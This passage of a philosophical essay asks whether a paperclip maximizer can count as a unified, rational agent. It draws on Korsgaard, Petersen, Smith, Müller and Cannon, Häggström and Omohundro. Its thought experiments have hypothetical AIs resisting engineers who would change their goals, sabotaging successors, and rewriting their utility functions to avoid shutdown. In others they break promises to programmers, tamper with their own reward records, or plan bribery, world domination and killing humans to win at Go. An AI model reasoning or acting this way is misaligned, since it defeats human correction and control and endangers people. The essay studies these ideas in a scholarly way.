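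Garnett also finds the ranking of souls hard to justify in terms of unity. Korsgaard writes that a just person would follow her own principles whatever happened to her. Garnett points out that the inferior souls can do this too. Whatever happens, the timocrat can try to do what is honourable, Jeremy can do what he most feels like doing, and the maximizer can take the action that scores highest. Firm commitment to a goal can't be what counts either, since the tyrant has more of it than anyone. The aristocratic soul is the one who will reconsider, for example by breaking a promise if the survival of the world depended on it.

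One might instead measure unity by results, since Jeremy's problem is that he gets nothing done. Chappell defends a link between wickedness and ineffectiveness, arguing that the terrifyingly capable villains, such as Richard III and Vito Corleone, are fictional, whereas Hitler didn't get up until ten and Himmler spent as much time as he could designing uniforms and medals. The history is debatable, and Chappell concedes in a footnote that Hitler may have been more effective in the 1930s. In any case, the link wouldn't apply to a machine that is stipulated to be highly effective.

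Chappell is less sure about Gauguin, who left his family to paint in Tahiti. The move seems to have made his life more unified but made him a worse husband and father, so integrity in Plato's sense may be different from moral integrity. If Gauguin could organize a life around painting even though it harmed other people, organizing one around paperclips seems possible too.

Garnett thinks the underlying problem is that "unity" means more than one thing. In a thin sense, an agent is unified if it has a settled procedure that lets one part speak for the whole, the way a foreign minister, but not a pundit, speaks for Canada. Any constitution provides this. Korsgaard also needs a richer sense, in which some constitutions unify an agent better than others and the moral one does so best. But a thing can need one kind of unity without needing another. For example, Frank Gehry designed his house in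 Santa Monica so that its parts would clash, which doesn't make it a defective house, and republics separate their powers on purpose.

The maximizer has unity in the thin sense, and it is freer of inner conflict than any human being. To fault the maximizer's unity, Korsgaard has to specify a kind of unity that the just person has and the machine lacks, and show that nothing can act without it. The most promising candidate is that the just person has considered her principle and adopted it as her own. That the maximizer has not done this may be a serious objection, but the objection concerns how the machine relates to its goal, and calling it a lack of unity adds little.

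### Future Tuesdays

An agent could be coherent at every moment but not over time. The standard example is Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. In Parfit's description, which Petersen (2016) quotes in *Superintelligence as superethical*, the man does care about what is happening to him once a Tuesday arrives. He has no false beliefs, and he accepts that the person who suffers on Tuesday will be just as much him. If Parfit was right to call the man's indifference irrational, perhaps making paperclips at the cost of every sentient being is irrational too.

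The philosopher Sharon Street worked out what life would be like for such a person, whom she called Hortense. Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little money on the anaesthetic, but she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and try to cancel. Street describes her as "a person at war with herself", because she has to plan against what she will want on Tuesday. She might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and the plan has to work even though her Tuesday self will know every detail of it.

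Hortense can also lose money. Suppose she is scheduled for a slightly painful operation on Wednesday. On Monday she pays $20 to have an agonizing operation on Tuesday instead. On Tuesday morning she pays another $20 to switch back. She has her original appointment again but is $40 poorer, even though her preferences may satisfy all four axioms on both days.

Bostrom replies that the man in Parfit's example could still be instrumentally impeccable. Petersen thinks the case of Hortense undermines this reply, because Bostrom himself holds that agents have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals, and Hortense seems to change hers twice a week.

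This doesn't follow, because someone can have a reason to prevent something without being able to. Hortense acts on that reason when she hires the thugs. Each of her two selves may be choosing the best available means to what she wants at the time, so Bostrom can keep his claim about each self while admitting that together they waste a lot of effort. Petersen is more convincing when he suggests, following Street, that there may be two agents in Hortense's body. This fits the idea that agents are unified by nature, and it allows each agent to be as clever as Bostrom likes.

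A preference can be strange without making the agent incoherent. Street set out to defend indifference to future Tuesdays, and she described a version without the internal conflict. In this version, a peculiar evolutionary history has produced someone who changes every seven days, so that on Tuesdays he still feels pain but doesn't mind it. He can book his operation for Tuesday and arrive calm. Petersen agrees that this man is coherent, and thinks we can now see him as someone who always avoids the distress that pain normally brings, including on Tuesdays.

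The paperclip maximizer is like the calm man and unlike Hortense. Its utility function stays the same from day to day and counts all the paperclips in an outcome, whenever they exist. Suppose it decides on Monday to strip its spare cooling system for metal on Tuesday, because it expects to gain 5,000 clips. If it learns nothing relevant overnight, Tuesday's calculation will give the same answer. If it learns that a heatwave is coming, it may change the plan, but its utility function would have favored the same change on Monday, given the same news. It therefore has no need to hire thugs to hold itself to the plan.

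The exception is the version that values clips linearly and without limit. It paid the St. Petersburg dealer to stay away because it foresaw that it would accept his offer. It is in Hortense's predicament, though its goal hasn't changed, because it takes precautions against a choice that its later self would make with better information.

Korsgaard asks for more than a goal that stays put. She discusses another of Parfit's characters, a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit great estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to become more conservative with age. So he signs a contract now that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her to. In Korsgaard's view he treats his future reasons as obstacles to get around, not as reasons, and this puts him in a state of civil war. She concludes that a unified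 agent has to treat its reasons as having force for all its selves, and in the end for other people too. (That conclusion depends on her views about willing universally.)

If the maximizer found out that engineers were planning to make it want staples, it would behave much like the nobleman. It would try to stop them and, if it failed, might sabotage the staple machine it was about to become. Garnett's reply to Korsgaard would help defend the maximizer's unity. A supremely virtuous person with good evidence that she was heading for a moral collapse might have a duty to limit the damage in advance, and she too would be plotting against her future self. Korsgaard can say that the virtuous woman regards the change as a decline, while the nobleman thinks only that he will have different values. The maximizer would be closer to the nobleman, since it wouldn't think that wanting staples was a mistake,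 only that it would lead to fewer paperclips. But by stipulation the maximizer's goal never changes. At worst, the case shows how it would treat a successor with a different goal, and it is doubtful that the successor would be the same agent.

### Petersen's route from future selves to everyone

Nagel and Parfit tried to extend people's concern for their own future selves to other people. The usual objection is that I later benefit from what I give up for my future self, but not from what I give up for a stranger. This assumes there is a clear fact about which future person is me. Petersen argues that for software there often won't be one, and that this could lead even a machine built to maximize paperclips towards ethics.

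The argument begins with the vagueness of the word "paperclip". It is unclear whether the word covers staples, C-clamps, a clip 20 nanometres long that couldn't hold any reasonable sort of paper, a clip so flimsy that it would snap at the first attempt, or a clip in a computer simulation. The most awkward case is an object that looks exactly like the clips on our desks but can never hold paper, because the machine is turning the paper and the people into more clips. The designers couldn't settle every such question in advance. Showing the machine a sample and telling it to make things like that wouldn't be enough either, because the designers would have to say in what respect the things should be like the sample (its history, perhaps, or the dust on its surface).

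The machine has to learn what its final goal is, which seems impossible. Learning means correcting oneself by some standard. If the machine has a standard for correcting its goal, that standard was already its final goal. Without one, any change to the goal is arbitrary and doesn't count as learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. But people do seem to learn their final goals. When Scrooge comes to value warmth over money, we think his values have improved, and saying that he wanted happiness from the start explains very little.

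Petersen's proposed solution is to use coherence as the standard. The machine tries to make the possible versions of its goal, the ways of achieving them and its beliefs about the world fit together, and it can revise any of them. A version of the goal fails this standard if it both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres, or if it requires clips made of a substance the machine believes doesn't exist. Petersen thinks coherence has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself.

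Bostrom's favoured design for a machine that learns values, which draws on work by Daniel Dewey, is an example of how this could go. The machine considers many possible utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on, and scores a possible world w by their weighted average. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives a formula that amounts to this:

Û(w) = Σᵢ P(Uᵢ is the right function | w) · Uᵢ(w)

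Being unsure of its goal doesn't by itself make such a machine harmless. The steel in an ordinary clip about three centimetres long would make more than three billion billion clips 20 nanometres long, since the ordinary clip is 1.5 million times as long. If utility is linear in clips, and the machine thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that tiny clips count, it will still value a tonne of tiny clips over three billion times as much as a tonne of ordinary ones. Much depends on what makes a utility function "the right one", which a fixed "value criterion" decides in Bostrom's design. He concedes that the machine never really changes its final goal, only its beliefs about what the goal is.

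Petersen argues that a machine with a settled plan relies on its future selves to carry it out. But software can duplicate itself, swap memories and rebuild its own personality, so Bostrom suggested that it might make more sense to identify such agents by their values, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies. Petersen calls anything later in the same thread a successor, whether it is the same machine or a descendant, and anything earlier a predecessor. The maximizer aims its successors at its own goals, so it must recognize that its predecessors aimed it at theirs. Finding out what they wanted is therefore at least highly relevant to finding out what it wants, and may be the same thing. Its predecessors include its human designers, who wanted clips that people could use, so the machine will settle on making useful paperclips.

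This doesn't yet make it ethical, because the designer might have been a mad scientist. Petersen imagines one who wants revenge on the boss of an office supply store and plans to turn everyone into paperclips. He answers that her goals have predecessors too, and that the machine won't find a sharp line between her goals and other people's. While everybody is still working out what they want, there is no settled fact about who belongs to which thread. The machine just finds a great many goals, many of them conflicting, and treats them as it treats its own unresolved goals, by looking for the most coherent way to fit them together. Petersen says that reasoning this way about the goals of all creatures plausibly *is* ethical reasoning. He compares it to Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want if they had thought things through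 better.

The paperclip maximizer can escape Petersen's argument at the first step. By definition, its utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so whether tiny clips count is already settled and it has nothing left to learn about its goal. Petersen admits that someone might specify a clip exactly, including the alloy, the shape and the permitted range of sizes, and that a machine with that goal might become superintelligent. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He is inclined to doubt that so simple a goal could support a real mind, but he doesn't claim to have shown this. He put the overall chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and in his later paper he called the comfort he had offered "pretty cold".

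Even a machine that was unsure what counted as a paperclip could deny that caring what its successors want commits it to deferring to its predecessors. It cares what its successors want because that affects how many clips they will make. Its predecessors' wishes are useful to it only as evidence about its own goal, and whether they are evidence depends on what the goal is. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to realize whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope. That AI would study Bostrom carefully. But a machine deciding on a minimum size for paperclips, by a standard that doesn't refer to its designers, has no such reason to defer to them. Similarly, evolution gave people various rewards that on average lead to reproduction, as Petersen mentions, but someone who understands this and uses contraception isn't being incoherent.

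The blurring of selves doesn't extend to everyone either. If a shared goal unites a thread, then people who want things other than paperclips aren't part of the maximizer's thread. The maximizer needs accurate beliefs about their goals, as it does about other facts, but it can have those beliefs without adopting the goals. Petersen's claim that threads have no sharp boundaries applies to a machine that hasn't yet worked out what it wants.

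### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith has an argument that doesn't depend on any vagueness in the goal. He, too, has written about future Tuesdays. Petersen notes that Smith concluded from the case that there is no clear distinction between theories that accept only procedural principles of rationality and theories that add substantive ones. Smith's constitutivism tries to derive something substantive from a fairly thin account of what agents are.

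According to Smith, an agent is something that forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to get what it wants. Just as a good toaster makes toast reliably, a good agent knows what its world is like and can satisfy its desires there. An ideal agent has both capacities to the fullest degree and exercises them even in unfavorable circumstances.

The two capacities can conflict. For example, a man who wants to believe that he is a great poet, whatever the evidence, would have to damage his ability to know things to satisfy this desire. Smith resolves this by giving the ideal agent a further desire, strong enough to prevail in such cases, not to interfere with its own exercise of its rational capacities.

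Smith then considers how reasoning extends over time. A woman working through a long proof relies on having checked the early steps properly and on still being able to think clearly at the end. So the ideal agent also wants not to interfere with its later reasoning, and wants to help ensure that it will have rational capacities to exercise. Finally, Smith argues that it would be arbitrary to limit these desires to oneself, because other agents have the same capacities as one's later self, and one can spoil or support theirs too. The ideal agent therefore wants not to interfere with anyone's exercise of their rational capacities, and wants to help everyone have them. On Smith's view, what people have reason to do depends on what their ideal counterparts would want, so he ends up with something close to ordinary morality.

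A paperclip maximizer can't have these desires, because they would be additional final goals. It also interferes with people's rational capacities, because turning people into paperclips destroys those capacities. If the argument works, the maximizer is far from an ideal agent, however good it is at getting what it wants.

The paperclip maximizer can object well before the argument gets to other people. It has a strong instrumental reason to keep its beliefs accurate, since mistakes would leave it with fewer paperclips. Unlike the would-be poet, it doesn't want to believe anything for its own sake. Accuracy and paperclips conflict only in contrived cases. Suppose a billionaire offers to make a trillion clips if the machine will rewrite its memory so that it believes the Moon is made of cheese. It would probably accept, knowingly giving up a small piece of knowledge to get far more of what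 it wants. Smith could say that this proves his point, because whether the machine keeps its true beliefs depends on what people offer it. But to call the trade a failure of agency, he has to assume that an ideal agent never makes such trades, and the thin account of agents he started with doesn't obviously imply that. Even if it did, a designer could protect the machine's beliefs without adding a desire, by putting its belief-forming system out of reach of the system that chooses its actions.

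The step from protecting one's own capacities to protecting other people's is weaker still. According to the paper, an ideal agent would protect its own capacities because its agency might otherwise break down. But a stranger's confusion doesn't make the maximizer any worse at knowing things or getting what it wants, unless it relies on the stranger, so being a good agent doesn't require it to help others be good agents.

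Smith's best reply is to borrow from Parfit. If no deep fact makes some later self *me*, then it is arbitrary to protect only the capacities that will be mine. This is a problem for an egoist, who has to explain why he cares especially about his own future. But the maximizer doesn't care which future minds are its own. It protects the ones it expects to produce paperclips, which might include its later stages, its copies, and a human factory manager while he is useful.

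## The capacity to question a final goal

Smith and Petersen both argue step by step from the maximizer's own reasoning to other people's interests. A more direct objection is that anything so intelligent should be able to ask whether paperclips are worth making, and to stop if they aren't. Most of this objection comes from Müller and Cannon (2021). Their paper, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticizes a common argument that AI could wipe out humanity, and doesn't offer a theory of what an agent is. The criticism depends on a claim about what general intelligence includes. If the claim is true, the maximizer seems to lack a capacity that ordinary people have.

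### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The argument they criticize has two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. If nobody can control a machine and it could have any goal, its goal might lead to human extinction, so superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

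Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, it means general intelligence, the kind people have. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", so a superintelligent machine has more of this same intelligence. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled more than 70 definitions into one of this kind, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

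An argument is invalid if a key word changes its meaning between the premises. General intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but that doesn't fix the argument, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for the instrumental part of a general intelligence, and the rest might still limit which goals it could have.

The argument needs a single meaning of "intelligence" that makes both premises true. If the word means general intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the orthogonality thesis, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think it a waste of time. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt the singularity claim, because a machine that is good only at reaching a set goal may never go beyond the problem its programmers gave it.

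### Widening the frame

AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it is no danger to anyone. Müller and Cannon ask what would have to change for such a program to become dangerous. They discuss AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's scenario of a computer whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. The computer realizes that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and that it must survive to play at all. It might even conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to win. To reach these conclusions, the computer has to step outside the frame of chess moves. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to move between frames as an important feature of general intelligence.

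They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem is always roughly how to fight and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battlefield changes. She may realize it would be better to withdraw and lose this battle to win the war.

The general does something the soldier doesn't, but she doesn't question her final goal. She gives up a battle to help win the war. To do what the maximizer supposedly can't, she would have to wonder whether the war was worth winning. Müller and Cannon give a better example, an adult who lets a small child win at chess because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Yet he, too, may have wanted a pleasant afternoon from the start, with chess only as a means to it.

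They then imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved AlphaGo that maximizes expected utility, and draw up two lists of thoughts. The first contains four that defenders of the standard argument suppose it can have:

- It could win by bribing its human opponent, so it will rob a bank to get the money.
- It can't win if it is turned off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances too.

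The second list contains ten realizations that the machine supposedly can't have. They include that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that stabbing people hurts them and should therefore be avoided, that some things are more important than its winning at Go, and that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can realize so much would stop short of realizing that reflecting on its goals is relevant. They write that "the line seems to be arbitrary".

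They conclude that no notion of intelligence is both general enough to make AI an existential risk and instrumental enough to exclude ethical reflection. But they admit that purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage, and that they may have made a mistake or missed a better argument.

### The standard behind the objection

Their claim about general intelligence implies that a system is generally intelligent only if it can reflect on its final goals and revise them in light of what it concludes. This standard is formal, since it doesn't name any goal as the right one.

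Müller and Cannon connect reflection on goals with moral responsibility. On a common account, people are responsible for an action only if they meet a condition about what they should have known and were responsive to reasons for and against it, including moral reasons. A machine that couldn't respond to such reasons might therefore act without being responsible for what it did. This doesn't yet make the capacity to question a final goal a standard of agency. For that, a constitutivist would have to claim that nothing acts at all, or nothing acts well, without the capacity.

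The standard is also ambiguous. An agent may be able to revise a goal without ever doing so, just as someone who can speak French may go for years without speaking it. And the phrase "in the light of what it concludes" doesn't specify what the conclusion has to be about. An agent might change its goal because it decides that the goal isn't worth pursuing, or because someone will pay it to change. Müller and Cannon are clearly interested in agents that judge a goal on its merits.

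### Häggström's answers

Müller and Cannon consider four ways a generally superintelligent machine could keep a bizarre goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to reflect but not do so. It might also reflect but never revise its goals, or revise them but not act on the revision. They reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

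That is a weak reason for rejecting them. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it allows for generally intelligent beings that revise their goals. The human example would count against the thesis only if every general intelligence had to be like us in this respect.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied a few months later in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He readily agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it would be better than people at nearly everything, including ethical reasoning. One could deny this by claiming that no goal is better than any other, which would leave nothing to reflect on. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who relies on such relativism should say so and defend it. Häggström doesn't rely on it. He is sceptical about objective moral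 truths, but says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

According to Häggström, the machine would constantly reflect on its instrumental goals, because choosing them well is a large part of being intelligent. He is less sure that it would reflect on its final goal. People seem to benefit from occasionally taking a detached look at their lives, and they do it more than other animals, so a still more intelligent being might do it more often. He admits that this is a wild extrapolation and that the outcome may depend on how engineers design the machine.

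He dismisses the idea that a machine might revise its goal and not act on the revision, because in his view a machine's goal just is what it acts to achieve. If its behaviour stays the same, so does its goal. A critic can avoid this objection by supposing instead that the machine concludes it ought to have a different goal but carries on as before. Müller and Cannon consider this possibility and say that anyone who adopts it needs to explain how moral insight can exist without moral motivation.

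The remaining possibility is that the machine would reflect on its goal but not revise it. Häggström himself holds this view, with some exceptions, and supports it by considering how the machine would compare two goals.

### Comparing goals by counting clips

If a paperclip maximizer wondered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would need a way to compare the two goals. Since its goal would still be to maximize paperclips, it would judge each goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce.

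Häggström gives no figures for this comparison, so suppose the machine expects to make 10²⁰ clips if it keeps its goal. If it switches, it will close its factories and leave the world with the billion (10⁹) clips that already exist. Measured in clips, keeping the goal is a hundred billion times better. Nothing the machine could learn about the value of ecosystems would affect this result unless it changed one of the two numbers.

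Häggström then supposes that an even more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the maximizer and demands that it adopt the same goal. The kidnapper can read its code, so the maximizer can't merely pretend to switch. If it refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ clips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximizer rewrites its goal because obeying yields 10¹⁷ clips and refusing yields almost none.

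With the numbers supposed here, the heap alone wouldn't have persuaded it, because 10¹⁷ is only a thousandth of the clips it expected to make without interference. It switches because of the threat. If it suspects a bluff, it has to consider four outcomes:

| | The kidnapper is serious | The kidnapper is bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 0 clips | 10²⁰ clips |
| Switch | 10¹⁷ clips | 10⁹ clips |

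If utility is the plain count, the machine should switch only if it is more than about 99.9% sure that the kidnapper is serious. If utility has a ceiling and equals n / (n + k), with k at one million, a billion clips already have a utility of 0.999 out of a possible 1, so switching loses almost no utility if the kidnapper is bluffing. This machine switches if the chance that the kidnapper is serious exceeds about 0.1%.

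(Häggström notes that the example works on the two classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. It apparently fails on functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial rival that is partly motivated by the thought that an agent could make itself immune to blackmail.)

### When goal preservation fails

Keeping one's final goal is thus an instrumental goal, and like any other it has exceptions. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost all systems would protect their utility functions, but that some exceptional ones would want to modify them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page from Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, gives examples. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep only some of its goals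 than be destroyed.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, list three situations in which Omohundro thought an agent might change its utility function. The agent might care directly about what the function looks like, need a lot of resources to store it, or want to make its threats believable. They focus on dealings with other agents, as in the third situation.

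In one of their stories, a paperclip maximizer about as intelligent as a person realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but both it and the programmers know it would break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give their desires as much weight as paperclips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would make 10²⁰ clips if it survived, but has only a 10% chance of surviving with its present goal. Keeping that goal yields an expected 10¹⁹ clips. If the new goal guarantees survival but halves its output, switching yields five times as many.

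According to Miller and his co-authors, it usually makes sense for an agent to change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its old utility function better, it cares how others will treat it, and those others can observe its utility function at least partly. A machine far more powerful than everything around it wouldn't meet these conditions, so it would keep its goal. They conclude that their examples contradict a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, but not the weaker claim that almost any such combination is possible in at least one environment.

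A series of such changes can also turn an agent against its original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks from peace would outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, although it judged each change to be an improvement at the time. It could have prevented this by ensuring, when it made the first change, that it would never accept a later one that was worse by its original goal.

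By stipulation, the paperclip maximizer's goal never changes, so these examples are about machines that are otherwise like it. These machines can revise a final goal for a reason, but they never consider whether the goal is worth pursuing. The kidnapped machine, for example, learns nothing about the value of ecosystems and would have agreed to maximize staples on the same terms.

### Having a thought and accepting it

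Häggström answers the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing two possible meanings of "accessible" in the list of thoughts for AlphaGo+++. A proposition is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true. It is strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true.

All the thoughts on the list are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because it can consider anything that people can. But greater intelligence can make a proposition less strongly accessible. In Häggström's example, a more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the proposition is false.

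He applies this to the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For a machine whose only goal is winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If other things are equal, including the number of wins, killing all humans has zero utility. The machine therefore rejects the thought because of its intelligence rather than a lack of it.

This works only if "utility" refers to the machine's own utility function. Müller and Cannon presumably meant something else, because in a discussion with LessWrong readers they used Bentham's idea of maximal pleasure and minimal pain to explain another item on the list, that maximal overall utility is better than minimal. Häggström accepts that the machine could work out how much pleasure and suffering a massacre would involve. He expects it to get the answer right and go ahead anyway, since its goal is to win at Go.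 So the distinction between considering a thought and accepting it explains less than it seems to, because the machine could do both for many items on the list and still have no reason to act on them.

Müller and Cannon told readers that they interpret the orthogonality thesis to imply that an agent can't even consider whether a world of great pleasure is better than one of great pain. One reader replied that an agent can consider any proposition without being moved by it. That seems right, because the thesis is about which levels of intelligence can be combined with which final goals, and it doesn't limit the questions an agent can think about.

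Another reader suggested a way to imagine caring about nothing except Go. Suppose you are certain that everyone you love is in a secret prison, and that you are in a simulation whose other inhabitants have no minds. The prisoners will go free if white wins a certain game of Go and be tortured forever if black wins. You would happily bribe whoever was playing black. You would still understand that winning by superior play is more honourable, but that wouldn't make you hesitate. The example makes the machine's behaviour easier to understand, but it gives you a very good reason to care about the game, so it can't show that anyone could care about Go in that way for its own sake, and the reader didn't claim that it did.

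### Is "no motive" a good enough answer?

The reply to Müller and Cannon is that the machine could question its goal but has no motive to change it. Dung (2024) gives the same reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, pointing out that a maximizer that changed its goal would probably get less of what it now wants.

This does show that the line between the two lists isn't arbitrary. Every thought on the first list is about something that would help AlphaGo+++ win, while those on the second are about things that would help only incidentally, if at all, as when keeping promises is good for its reputation. But AlphaGo+++ could have all fourteen of these thoughts.

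But one can restate the complaint in terms of motives. Suppose the maximizer concludes, by whatever reasoning convinces people, that paperclips aren't worth making. Its other conclusions can change what it does, but this one can't, because the maximizer is specified so that a conclusion affects its choices only by changing the number of clips it expects. As a claim about all intelligent agents, this amounts to saying that nothing can motivate an agent unless it serves a goal the agent already has. Dung acknowledges that defenders of the orthogonality thesis rely on this claim. Anyone who thinks a judgment about what is worthwhile can motivate an agent by itself will reject it.

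People look like counterexamples, since they seem to change their final goals. A LessWrong reader suggested that these goals were never final. On this view, someone who stops wanting chocolate after reading about its fat content has discovered that they care more about being thin. Dung suggests that human final goals may be more like the drives to eat and breathe, which nobody abandons through reasoning. Häggström goes further and attributes our flexibility to confusion. He thinks we can't see clearly what our final goals are, if we have any, so we try various things until one suits us. He considers the closest human match for the maximizer's clarity of purpose to be a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

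Comparing the maximizer to an addict doesn't help its case, since many addicts wish they were free of the craving and we don't normally admire their steadfastness. But the maximizer's opponents still need a reason to think that reflection would lead any intelligent agent away from paperclips, and the fact that people change their goals is not enough.

Several readers pressed Müller and Cannon on this. An adult who steps back from a game of chess with a child may decide that the point is to have fun, or that the child should learn that the world is a hard place. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist might both become far more intelligent without either changing sides. Müller and Cannon answered that they were assuming only that the results of reflection wouldn't be random. As one reader objected, results can be terrible without being random. Another complained that the paper shows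 only that people change their instrumental goals, not their final ones. Müller and Cannon wondered in reply whether an agent needs some fixed goal to judge anything at all, but they said that answering that would take a theory of normative judgment, which they didn't have.

Häggström, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes an agent's final goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal could settle almost anywhere. At the other extreme, it would always end up at the same point, wherever it started. There could also be a moderate number of points where it could settle, so that some strange goals would survive reflection and others wouldn't. Müller and Cannon's paper gives no way to tell whether the goal of maximizing paperclips would survive.

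### Lindenfors's question

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent maximizer couldn't see that ecosystems are more valuable than office supplies by some more fundamental measure, and change its goal. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal would never have been to maximize paperclips, but something like "maximize paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

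Häggström later conceded that this has "a bit of circularity to it", because he was assuming that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he was defending. He was right to concede this. By definition, a paperclip maximizer won't abandon paperclips for something worthier, but that doesn't tell us whether a highly intelligent machine can be a paperclip maximizer, just as the definition of a lifelong bachelor doesn't tell us whether a very charming man can remain one.

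The theory also risks becoming untestable. If every apparent change of final goal shows only that we were wrong about the original goal, no behaviour could count as a change. Miller and colleagues reason similarly about a machine that tampers with its own record of success instead of pursuing its supposed goal. They say that we were mistaken about the goal, which had always been a high number in its records. That may be the best description, but it needs evidence from outside the theory, such as how the machine makes its choices.

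A LessWrong reader offered AIXI-tl as an independent example. This is a mathematical description of an extremely intelligent agent that would need too much computing power for anyone to build. It has a fixed goal, and nothing in the mathematics makes that goal unstable. Another reader replied that AIXI can't reason about goals at all, so it can't be an example of something that reasons about them and leaves them unchanged. The paper makes the same point, according to its authors. Both sides agree about how AIXI works but disagree about whether a system that can't revise its goal is generally intelligent.

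The paperclip maximizer is a better test because its model of itself includes its goal. Suppose a university offers it 1,000 clips for the best possible essay on why paperclips are worthless, and writing the essay would use only a few clips' worth of electricity. The maximizer would study the arguments and anticipate the replies, and its essay might convince every philosopher who read it. It would then collect the fee and go back to making paperclips. If writing such an essay counts as reflecting on a goal, the maximizer can do so as well as anyone.

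Müller and Cannon could reply that writing an essay against a goal isn't the same as questioning it. A barrister can make an excellent case without wondering whether it is true. But the maximizer may well believe any sound argument in its essay, since its beliefs fit its evidence. It still can't let that belief count against making paperclips, except through the belief's effect on the number of clips.

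So if the standard requires only the ability to examine a final goal and work out what can be said against it, the maximizer meets it. If it requires an agent to be able to give up a final goal because the goal isn't worth pursuing, the maximizer fails, and no increase in its intelligence would help. To turn this failure into a defect of agency, a critic would need to show that agents must have some source of motivation besides the final goals they already have. Müller and Cannon don't attempt this, and the existence of people who change their minds doesn't establish it. (Whether a goal that survives the maximizer's kind of examination has its endorsement is a separate question.)

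## Reflective endorsement of the goal

Reflective endorsement means approving of one's own goal or motive after examining it. A machine that writes a convincing essay against paperclips and then goes back to making them has examined its goal, but we still don't know whether it approves of that goal. Some philosophers think that a full agent, unlike an animal or a clever tool, must approve of what it wants in this way, as well as wanting it and pursuing it efficiently. The best-known accounts come from Harry Frankfurt, who describes a structure of desires, and from Korsgaard, who describes a test that a motive has to pass in the lectures *The Sources of Normativity* (1992).

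### Frankfurt's addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) calls desires to do things first-order desires. Somebody's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act. People also have second-order desires, or desires about their desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them better, without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions, the stronger attitude of wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. He holds that nothing is a person without them.

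Frankfurt calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". Animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton may be deliberate and reason very well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, because he wants his desire to abstain to prevail. The wanton addict may also feel pulled both ways, but has no preference about which desire prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his craving, and if it began to fade he would try to renew it. His will isn't free, since the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug freely, because he has made the craving his own.

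The paperclip maximizer's utility function ranks every outcome, including those in which some other goal moves it. It therefore has preferences about its own goal, even though its specification mentions no attitude to that goal. Suppose an engineer threatens to replace the goal with a desire for staples. The maximizer expects 10²⁰ clips if it keeps its goal and almost none if it doesn't, so it strongly prefers to go on being moved by the paperclip goal. In Frankfurt's terms, it wants its desire for paperclips to be its will, so it is like the willing addict rather than a wanton.

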